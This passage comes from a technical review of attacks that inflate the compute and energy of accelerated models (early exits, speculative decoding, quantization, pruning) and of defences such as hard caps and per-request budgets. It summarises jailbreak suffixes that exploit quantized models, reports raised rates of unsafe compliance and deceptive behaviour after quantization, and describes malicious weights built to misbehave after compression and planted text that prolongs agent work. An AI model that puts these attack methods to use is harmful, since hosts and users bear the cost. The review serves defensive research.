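| Hydra | 1.92 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 1.58 |
| Separate small model | 1.57 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| Medusa | 1.52 | 1.05 | 1.69 | 1.22 |

EAGLE-3 had the largest speed-up and lost the most, but under greedy decoding it was still faster than five of the other six methods. With sampling, it fell from first place to fifth out of six. Each figure is an average over three suffixes, whose effects sometimes differed a lot, so small differences between the figures mean little.

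The pattern also depends on the task. On math problems, EAGLE-3 under attack ran 2.74 times as fast as plain decoding, which is faster than five of the other methods ran on ordinary prompts. On programming problems, the attack slowed EAGLE-3 by only 4 percent, while the separate small model, which was much slower to begin with, lost 23 percent of its speed.

A host could use such figures to choose a method for the traffic it expects. With greedy decoding on summaries, EAGLE-3 takes less total time than EAGLE-2 until attacked requests produce about 47 percent of the output tokens. With sampling, Hydra becomes faster than EAGLE-3 at about 20 percent, although Hydra's looser acceptance test can change the answers. These break-even points assume that the host runs one request at a time, as in the experiments.

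### Are models with early exits easier to fool?

Some early research on exits found that they made models more robust. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced PABEE, the rule that stops a model once enough exits in a row agree, and tested it against TextFooler, an automated attack that changes words until the model gives a wrong answer. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut the accuracy of a full ALBERT model from 89.6 to 5.5 percent. With PABEE, accuracy fell from 89.9 to 19.3 percent. An exit rule based on confidence helped less, leaving accuracy at 9.2 percent.

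Zhou and colleagues attribute PABEE's greater robustness to the attacker having to fool several classifiers at once. Their theory of why PABEE improves ordinary accuracy assumes that the exits make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, if each exit is wrong 20 percent of the time, the first five will all be wrong on only about one text in 3,000. But an attacker can search for words that mislead all the exits together, so this calculation gives no guarantee under attack. With PABEE, the model was less fragile but still got four out of five attacked SNLI questions wrong.

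PABEE stops early only when several consecutive exits agree, which makes it harder to fool but easier to slow down. An attacker has to mislead all of those exits to get a wrong answer early, but a single disagreement at the right layer can prevent an early stop. Coalson and colleagues demonstrated this slowdown. Making a confidence-based exit rule stricter involves the same tradeoff. Developers could ease it by training better exits, but they can't remove it just by adjusting the threshold.

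*Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* concludes that image models with early exits are more robust than fixed ones. Its main evidence is that attack images built on a fixed model fooled early-exit models less often than images built on an early-exit model fooled fixed ones. This helps an operator whose attacker wrongly assumes that the model is fixed, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who knows about the exits.

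The same paper introduces Early Attack, which does use the exits. It searches for an image that changes the answer at every early exit but not at the last one, so a fixed model's answer would not change. The attack succeeded on 81 to 97 percent of images in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, and on 11 and 35 percent in the other two.

The attack doesn't require the early exits to be confident. An unsure exit would pass the image on to the next layers, so some of the attack's images would cause a delay instead of a wrong answer. The paper recommends adding more exits, because exits that are close together are harder to fool separately from the last exit. Each extra exit adds some computation.

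Ordinary attacks, which aim to change a model's answer, sometimes delayed these models too. On a dataset with 100 classes, more than 45 percent of the images altered by one simple attack left the model at least two exits later than the originals. The paper describes this loss of efficiency as insignificant, but it might matter to a host with little spare capacity.

### Training every exit against attack

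In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that a model can be accurate, robust and efficient at once. They added early exits to image classifiers and trained them on attacked images. They then attacked the exits singly and all together, and measured robustness by the most damaging attack. The table shows their results for ResNet-38.

| Version | Correct, ordinary images | Correct, worst attack | Operations per image |
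|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained on attacks | 83.6% | 42.3% | 79.4 million |
| With exits, ordinary training | 92.4% | 0.01% | 29.4 million |
| With exits, trained on attacks on the last exit | 83.7% | 5.6% | 48.3 million |
| With exits, trained on attacks on all exits | 83.8% | 43.3% | 57.8 million |
| Compressed and defended together (ATMC) | 83.8% | 43.0% | 56.8 million |

Exits are a serious weakness if the developer defends only the last one, because an attacker can then target an earlier one. When training covered every exit, the network was about as accurate as the defended fixed model, with and without an attack, and used 27 percent less computation. A second network, MobileNetV2, had much the same result with 30 percent less computation. This is good evidence that early exits don't have to make wrong answers more likely in image models.

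The last row of the table shows ATMC, a fixed compressed network that two of the same researchers had helped design a year earlier to be both small and robust. Under attack, it came within 0.3 points of the best early-exit network while using slightly less computation. Hu and colleagues present this as a narrow win for early exits, but their attacks only tried to cause wrong answers. An attacker who wanted to waste computation could try to push the early-exit network to its maximum of about 81 million operations, whereas ATMC would always use 56.8 million. For an operator worried about both kinds of attack, ATMC looks like the better choice.

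### Other efficient designs

Some models need less computation because of their basic design. *Towards Resilient and Efficient LLMs* (Fan and Tao, 2024) compares three language models with 1.3 billion weights each, all trained on the same amount of the same text. Transformer++ uses standard attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. The Gated Linear Attention (GLA) model uses a form of attention that grows only in proportion to the length. The MatMul-free model replaces most multiplications with additions, using weights limited to three values.

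They trained each model further on four language tasks and tested it on AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection of adversarial texts for those tasks.

| Model | Memory used in training | Accuracy, ordinary text | Accuracy, adversarial text | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 58% | 85.8% | 72.3% | 15.7% |
| GLA | 48% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 11.2% |
| MatMul-free | 43% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 12.7% |

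Both efficient models scored about two points below Transformer++ on ordinary texts and slightly above it on adversarial ones. This is weak evidence against a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. When attacks altered an ordinary text, between 8.4 and 9.3 percent of each model's correct answers became wrong. GLA's clearest advantage was on examples that people had written from scratch, where it got 32 percent right compared with 17 percent for Transformer++. Fan and Tao didn't search for new attacks on each model, and they measured efficiency by memory use during training, not by computation at inference.

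### Quantized and pruned language models

Quantization is far more common than these designs, and recent measurements of its effect on robustness are mixed. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on programming problems before and after quantization. They altered the instructions by capitalising random letters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The quantized model was more robust in 51.6 percent of the comparisons and the original in 42.9 percent.

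Fang and colleagues conclude that quantization can make models more reliable. But the quantized model was more robust in 65 comparisons and less robust in 54, with 7 ties, which is close to what chance would produce. Their robustness score also favours weaker models because it compares absolute losses. If an original model fell from 60 to 50 percent and its quantized version from 50 to 41, the score would favour the quantized version, even though it lost a larger share of its correct answers. It is safer to conclude that quantization made no consistent difference against random edits. Models with 1 to 3 billion weights tended to gain robustness and those above 7 billion tended to lose some, so the average may hide a loss of robustness in larger models.

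Compression might also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared a 16-bit version of the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B with three quantized versions. Simple 4-bit quantization raised the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled from 14.7 to 19.0 percent, and its rate of deceptive behaviour from 42.7 to 53.7 percent. The share of unsafe requests fulfilled was 13.3 percent with 8-bit quantization and 11.0 percent with AWQ, a method that protects the most important weights and usually stores them in 4 bits. Both were below the 16-bit model's rate. Deceptive behaviour rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points with either method. Each test had 300 prompts, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the damage depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits.

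Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for a suffix that would make the simple 4-bit version comply while the 16-bit version refused. On 426 new prompts, the 4-bit version already complied 8.2 percentage points more often without a suffix. The suffix widened the gap to 13.6 points, mostly by making the 16-bit version refuse more often, and raised the 4-bit version's compliance only from 44.1 to 46.2 percent. In this test, reducing precision therefore increased compliance more than adding the suffix did.

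The smaller Qwen3-1.7B degraded much more at 4 bits. It complied with 78 percent of unsafe requests, up from 57 percent, but 42 percent of its responses were highly repetitive, so some of that rise may be nonsense that the judge counted as compliance. *UniComp* (2026), which evaluates pruning, quantization and distillation together, reports a similar mistake, in which an automatic judge labelled a refusal with garbled spelling as harmful. Repetition could also increase compute use, since a model stuck in a loop keeps writing until it reaches its limit. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't measure whether the longer answers offset any of the saving.

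The effect of pruning is similarly disputed. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning makes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts more similar, so safety training fails more often, and calls this a "Security-Efficiency Paradox". *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues more broadly that even small undirected changes, such as rounding errors from quantization, may weaken safety training.

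*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), by contrast, describes a method that removes weights from Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to reduce unsafe behaviour. Four automated attacks succeeded 46 to 54 percent of the time on the original model. After pruning, three succeeded 14 to 22 percent of the time and the fourth less than 1 percent. The pruned model also avoided the excessive refusals that another defence caused. Removing weights therefore does not always weaken safety training. The result doesn't show that pruning for speed is safe, because a developer who prunes for speed chooses different weights.

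Compression can also be dangerous when the supplier of a model is hostile. Agnihotri and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which the attacker publishes weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) presents an attack that exploits pruning. These attacks are a reason to test a model again after compressing it, but they aren't evidence that compression weakens a trustworthy model.

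### What defences take away

A defence can reduce the savings in energy and compute, make answers less accurate, or reject legitimate requests. The table compares defences that researchers have tested or proposed.

| Defence | Saving | Accuracy | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of PABEE (Coalson and colleagues) | Lost completely at the original setting | Mostly kept | None refused |
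| Faster adversarial training of BERT (Varma and colleagues) | About half of the layers skipped, even under attack | 8 to 18 points lower | None refused |
| Adversarial training of all exits (Hu and colleagues) | Down from 63% to 27% | 8.6 points lower | None refused |
| Plain decoding when drafts fail | Lost on those requests | Unchanged | None refused |
| Bounded Escalation with a shared limit | Kept | 4 points lower | 52% of anonymous escalations rejected |

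Different people bear the losses. A slower model raises the host's costs, a less accurate one affects every user, and the shared limit in Bounded Escalation mainly affects anonymous users. Gu and colleagues similarly warn that limits on work can make a service less useful and less fair.

Adversarial training makes every ordinary request slower or less accurate, even if no attack ever comes, whereas switching to plain decoding affects only the requests whose drafts fail. In Hu and colleagues' figures, the ordinarily trained network uses 29.4 million operations per image and the defended network uses 57.8 million. If attackers could push the ordinarily trained network to 81 million, its average would exceed the defended network's only if at least 55 percent of the images were attacks. Adversarial training may still be worthwhile for its effect on the answers, but it is a poor way to save computation.

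This estimate assumes that 29.4 million is the figure for ordinary images. Hu and colleagues' operation counts change with the type of attack, so some of them apparently include attacked images. In a test with a simpler attack, the ordinarily trained network saved only 17 percent of the computation, compared with 25 percent for the network trained on attacked images. Such training therefore seems to make the saving smaller but steadier.

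Varma and colleagues' defended BERT used a little over six layers under attack. A model with only six layers seems to be more accurate for similar compute, and no input can make it run more layers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, BERT cut down to six layers lost 4.4 points on the reasoning task MNLI and 2.5 points on film reviews. BERT-of-Theseus, a better six-layer compression, lost only 2.2 and 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training and perhaps different tasks.

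### Is the conflict necessary?

Hu and colleagues cite a proof that, in a simplified setting, accuracy on ordinary images can conflict with accuracy on attacked ones. They also cite an argument that a robust classifier has to be more complex than an ordinary one. Both concern whether a classifier's answers are correct, and neither sets a minimum for how much extra computation an attacker can cause.

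Part of the gap between average and maximum computation is unavoidable if requests differ in difficulty. Hu and colleagues note that some images need the whole network, even though most can exit early. A system that answers hard requests well and saves work on easy ones must use more computation than average on the hard ones. Anyone can exploit this by sending only hard requests. To close the gap, the host would have to give hard requests too little computation or easy ones too much.

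The rest of the gap comes from misjudged difficulty and failed guesses, which developers can reduce but probably not eliminate. In speculative decoding, a drafter that matched the target model on every possible text would be as capable as the target, and the host could run the drafter alone. As long as the drafter is weaker, the two models will disagree on some text. It is an open question how hard an attacker must work to find such text and whether it can be hidden in someone else's prompt.

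Most experiments so far have tested methods whose developers optimised average speed and accuracy. Jones and colleagues attacked drafters as their developers had released them, and Hu and colleagues trained their network to classify attacked images correctly, but not to limit the compute it used on them. Researchers who trained BERT against slowdown recovered some of the lost speed, so optimising for the average explains at least part of the weakness. Nobody has shown how much of the weakness would remain in a large language model whose training also penalised high compute use under attack. A convincing test would compare such a model with a fixed compressed model of equal accuracy, on traffic that includes some attacks.

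## Limiting what one request can cost

Better training may narrow the gap between average and maximum resource use, but a host still has to decide how much compute and energy one request may use. It can try to detect hostile requests, train or prompt the model to use less, or stop every request at a fixed limit, called a hard cap.

In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues rank the controls on long reasoning by what they guarantee. A hard cap guarantees a maximum length. A statistically calibrated stopping rule gives a guarantee that depends on assumptions about future requests. Training a model to reason briefly lowers the measured length but guarantees no maximum, and a model can fail to follow an instruction to be brief.

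### Recognising or cleaning hostile inputs

Filters work well on attacks that look strange. Liu and colleagues tested filters that flagged every Engorgio prompt but almost none of their own ReasoningBomb puzzles, which read like normal prose. Checking only the prompt caught 0.2 percent of the puzzles, and also checking the first 2,000 tokens of each response helped little. Checking more of the response might catch more puzzles, but the host would already have spent the compute to generate it.

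Rathnasuriya and colleagues tested two simple ways of cleaning images, JPEG compression and smoothing. After one attack stretched a captioning model's output from 10.7 to 62 tokens, JPEG compression brought it back to 11, but the captions still matched human ones only about half as well as before the attack. Smoothing barely helped. On an image classifier with early exits, smoothing raised the efficacy score from 0.01 to 0.33, while JPEG compression raised it only to 0.08. The score before the attack was 0.54.

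A standard classifier trained to detect the attacked images was right between 51 and 86 percent of the time, depending on the model and attack. Cleaning the images first could make detection worse. In one test, JPEG compression cut the detection rate on attacked images from 64.5 to 29.1 percent, while the detector's confidence rose. A host that uses both cleaning and detection should therefore run the detector on the original image.

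None of these attackers expected the cleaning. Gu and colleagues report a test on an image cascade with an attacker who did, and who treated the cleaning step as part of the model and searched for changes that survived it. With all twelve cleaning methods, at least 99.8 percent of the attacked images still went to the compute-heavy model. DefQ's designers, who built a compression-based defence for early-exit models, had conjectured that such methods would withstand an adaptive attacker.

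Text has no close equivalent of JPEG compression. A host can paraphrase a prompt or correct its spelling, but a puzzle that takes a long time to solve will still take a long time after paraphrasing.

### Asking or training for shorter reasoning

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TALE, a method that prompts the model to estimate how many tokens a question needs, then puts that number in the prompt as a budget. On six sets of mathematics questions, TALE cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 to 149 tokens, while accuracy fell from 83.8 to 81.0 percent. On the college-level set, accuracy fell further, from 78 to 70 percent.

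A token budget in the prompt does not enforce a limit. In one example, the model wrote 258 tokens without a budget, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues found that output often grows again when the budget is too small to be feasible.

TALE also estimates the budget from the question, which the attacker may have written. A puzzle that looks like a lot of work would probably get a large budget. Gu and colleagues add that a malicious customer can remove or alter the instruction.

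Training can shorten a model's reasoning without an instruction to be brief. *CoT-Valve* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains a small addition to the model's weights with adjustable strength, and increasing the strength shortens the reasoning. On school mathematics, this cut the average output of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. On harder competition problems, output fell from 6,827 to 4,629 tokens, with one more wrong answer.

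A lower average does not necessarily mean a lower maximum. If an attack can still make the model reach a limit of 8,000 tokens, the amplification factor on school mathematics would rise from about 11 to 36, though the host would still be better off.

A third method, described in *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly measures during reasoning how confident the model would be if it had to answer now. The software stops the reasoning if confidence rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its tokens, and is meant to catch questions that the model is unlikely to solve and that would otherwise run to the token limit.

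The deployer chooses an acceptable rate *ε* of errors caused by stopping early. The method then sets the thresholds on a sample of questions with known answers, so that

*P*(error rate ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. To achieve this, it adds a safety margin to the error rate measured on the sample, and the margin is larger for smaller samples. In tests with 50 sample questions, the error rate on new questions stayed below the target. Without the margin, it often went above.

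This guarantee covers errors rather than token use, and it depends on later questions resembling the sample, but an attacker can choose questions that don't. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the guarantee held when the questions changed between mathematics and science, but the lower threshold became less reliable when the sample questions needed much shorter reasoning than the later ones.

The lower threshold might still help against puzzles with no solution, because it stops the reasoning when confidence never rises. To prolong the reasoning, an attacker would have to keep confidence between two thresholds that move closer together. That looks harder than delaying a stop when there is only an upper threshold, but nobody has tried it. The main experiments on TALE, CoT-Valve and Conformal Thinking included no attacks, so their savings are evidence only about ordinary use.

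### Scheduling by past use

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines detection with a limit on length. The system gives each user a separate queue and a reputation score. After a request finishes, the system compares its running time, memory, processor use and length with those of past ordinary requests. Unusual requests lower the user's score, and users with higher scores go first.

The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's next answers:

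limit = *L*<sub>min</sub> + (*S* / *S*<sub>0</sub>) × (*L*<sub>max</sub> − *L*<sub>min</sub>)

where *S* is the current score, *S*<sub>0</sub> is the score of a new user, *L*<sub>min</sub> is twice the average answer length and *L*<sub>max</sub> is the system's maximum. Past this limit, the software makes the end token more probable.

Zhang and colleagues simulated ten users with five requests each, using six open models and three published attacks. Under one attack, PD3F completed nearly 500 percent more ordinary requests per second than a first-come, first-served server. About 99 percent of the requests its detector flagged were attacks.

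These attacks did not adapt to the defence, but the formula suggests that an attacker could do so easily by opening a new account for every request. A new user starts with *S* = *S*<sub>0</sub>, so the limit would always equal *L*<sub>max</sub>. PD3F could also penalise an honest user who regularly sends hard problems, because those requests take unusually long too.

According to the paper, PD3F performs about as well as ordinary scheduling when there is no attack. This was broadly true of five of the six models, four of which finished 9 to 20 percent sooner. The sixth, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, took 7,916 seconds with PD3F instead of 4,750.

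### Why a hard cap is difficult to evade

A hard cap treats hostile and ordinary requests alike, so it has no detection error for an attacker to exploit. Gu and colleagues point out that attackers can make a detector less accurate by working harder, whereas the downside of a cap depends on where the operator sets it. That downside falls on ordinary requests that need more than the cap allows. Bounded Escalation applies the same principle by limiting how many requests reach the larger model.

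In Liu and colleagues' simulated server, a lower token cap reduced the damage from ReasoningBomb puzzles. When the puzzles replaced a tenth of the requests, the server completed 49.8 percent fewer ordinary requests per minute with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, and 28.5 percent fewer with a cap of about 4,000. Ten percentage points of each loss came from replacing a tenth of the ordinary requests, so the lower cap removed more than half of the remaining loss.

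The lower cap would also cut off many legitimate answers, such as DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to competition problems. A model that reaches the cap may have no answer yet, or only a rushed one. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) presents a method for this situation that uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether the service should submit the answer. This can reduce the number of wrong answers users see, but it can't finish the work the cap interrupted.

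### Capping what goes in and what comes out

A cap limits a stage's work only if it applies before the work happens. Gu and colleagues call a limit on a stage's input an *admission cap* and a limit on its output an *emission cap*.

In object detectors, for example, researchers changed the step that removes overlapping boxes so that it returned at most 10 boxes instead of 300. Under four attacks, the number returned fell from 152–300 to 6–8. But common software compares all the boxes before shortening the list, so the cap reduces the next stage's work without reducing the number of comparisons.

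TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects through a video, caps the number of objects that enter the matching step. This cap alone cut the tracking time under attack from 140 to 12.6 milliseconds per frame. Such caps can also discard useful information. In a related system, the cap that removed almost all of the slowdown kept only 42 percent of the detections on ordinary video.

With language models, a limit on how many retrieved documents enter the prompt is an admission cap. Shortening a finished summary before the user sees it is an emission cap, and it saves no computation. A limit that counts only the visible answer does not restrict hidden reasoning.

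A limit on output tokens caps the number of decoding steps, because the software can stop after any token. It doesn't limit prefill, the reading of the prompt, so a 100,000-token prompt with a one-word answer passes any output limit. The RepetitionCurse attack overloaded a few experts with 20,000-token prompts and one-token replies. A host therefore needs an input limit as well, though some prompts will still take longer than others of the same length.

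The computation per token can still vary under an output limit, so an attack that causes draft tokens to be rejected still works. The host can also cap each request's passes through the target model or its machine time, and switch off speculative decoding when it stops helping.

### Why separate limits do not add up

Suppose an agent can read up to 8,000 tokens and write up to 2,000 in each call to the model. An ordinary task takes four calls and uses 12,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens in total. If planted text keeps the agent working for 20 calls at these limits, it uses 160,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, about 13 and 33 times the ordinary amounts, even though no call exceeds its limits.

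Limits on each call cap the whole task only if the number of calls is also limited, and even then the cap may be far too high. A limit of 5,000 output tokens for the whole task would stop the agent during its third call.

Work can also move to a stage that has no limit. When researchers added TrackShield's cap to a different tracker, an earlier step that identifies each object remained vulnerable and accounted for 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking took under attack.

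A host can avoid both problems by keeping a single compute budget for each request. Every stage, including the router, the judge and any retry, checks what remains before it starts and deducts what it uses. The budget should be in machine time or a similar unit, since tokens from different models take different amounts of compute. Gu and colleagues call for a global accounting layer of this kind but found no defence shown to limit an attack across a whole system.

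### Setting a budget from ordinary traffic

TrackShield sets its caps at the 99th percentile of ordinary use, the level that 99 percent of cases stay below. A deployer of a reasoning model could do the same. Suppose the deployer has 5,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, and the 99th percentile is 12,000 output tokens. The figures below are invented, but the average lengths for short questions and competition mathematics are close to those measured for DeepSeek-R1.

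| Type of request | Requests per day | Average tokens | Requests cut off | Share cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 90,000 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| Programming and documents | 9,000 | 3,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1,000 | 18,000 | 820 | 82% |
| All requests | 100,000 | 1,170 | 1,000 | 1% |

The budget cuts off 1 percent of all requests but 82 percent of the competition problems. If 50 students sent all the competition problems, each would lose about 16 of their 20 daily requests. If long requests were instead spread randomly across all users, about 18 percent of users would lose at least one request a day.

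The cut-off requests still use 12,000 tokens each. Together they use 12 million tokens a day, about a tenth of the original total, on answers that may be useless. Some users will then try again and double the waste from their requests.

In return, the deployer limits any one request to about 10 times the ordinary average use, compared with 27 times under a limit of 32,000 tokens. If a tenth of requests were attacks that reached the limit, average use would rise to at most 1.9 times its ordinary level, compared with 3.6 times under the higher limit. If the 99.9th percentile were 30,000 tokens, a budget at that level would cut off only 100 ordinary requests a day but would give up nearly all of this protection.

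Gu and colleagues prefer budgets that adapt to the difficulty of the question. This would help the students, but an attacker can try to mislead software that estimates difficulty from the text. A safer option is to let users ask for a larger budget, and either limit how many of these requests each account can make or charge for them. Users could still get around a free allowance by opening many accounts.

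The deployer also has to calculate the percentile from clean traffic. If 2 percent of the logged requests were attacks longer than any ordinary request, the 99th percentile would be the length of an attack.

### Testing an accelerated system before release

A developer can often measure the maximum compute and energy a request can use without searching for an attack. The developer runs the system with test software that disables every early exit, keeps every token, rejects every draft or escalates every request. This gives the maximum for a given input and output length. A search for hostile inputs then shows how close an attacker can get to it. The search alone doesn't establish a maximum, because a better search might find a worse input. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or checked exhaustively.

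Developers should search for the most demanding requests with the system's caps and filters switched on, and the simulated attacker should know about them. They should report the average, 99th percentile and highest observed energy or compute use per request, along with the upper limit. They should also report accuracy, since a defence can reduce computation by returning bad answers. Increases under attack should be given both as ratios and in absolute terms. In a study of three low-power spiking networks, the one with the smallest ratio under a reusable attack, 1.09, had the largest estimated increase in energy per input because it used the most energy to begin with.

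An attack's measured effect can depend on batch size. Rathnasuriya and colleagues report an attack on activation sparsity that raised memory use by 12 percent with two images in a batch and by 1.8 percent with 16. Even without an attack, a larger batch can turn the saving from speculative decoding into a loss. A test should therefore cover a single request, a typical batch and the largest batch the host expects to run. It should also mix attacked and ordinary requests in the same batch and record how long the ordinary ones wait.

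Developers need to measure energy separately from speed, because a faster system can use more energy. They can read the chip's power sensor throughout a run and divide the total energy by the number of completed requests. A meter on the whole machine also includes the energy used by the processor, memory and cooling fans. On a phone, the battery level is a crude but useful check. Rathnasuriya and colleagues cite an attack on a translation model that drained 30 percent of a phone's battery in 300 runs, compared with 1 percent for ordinary text.
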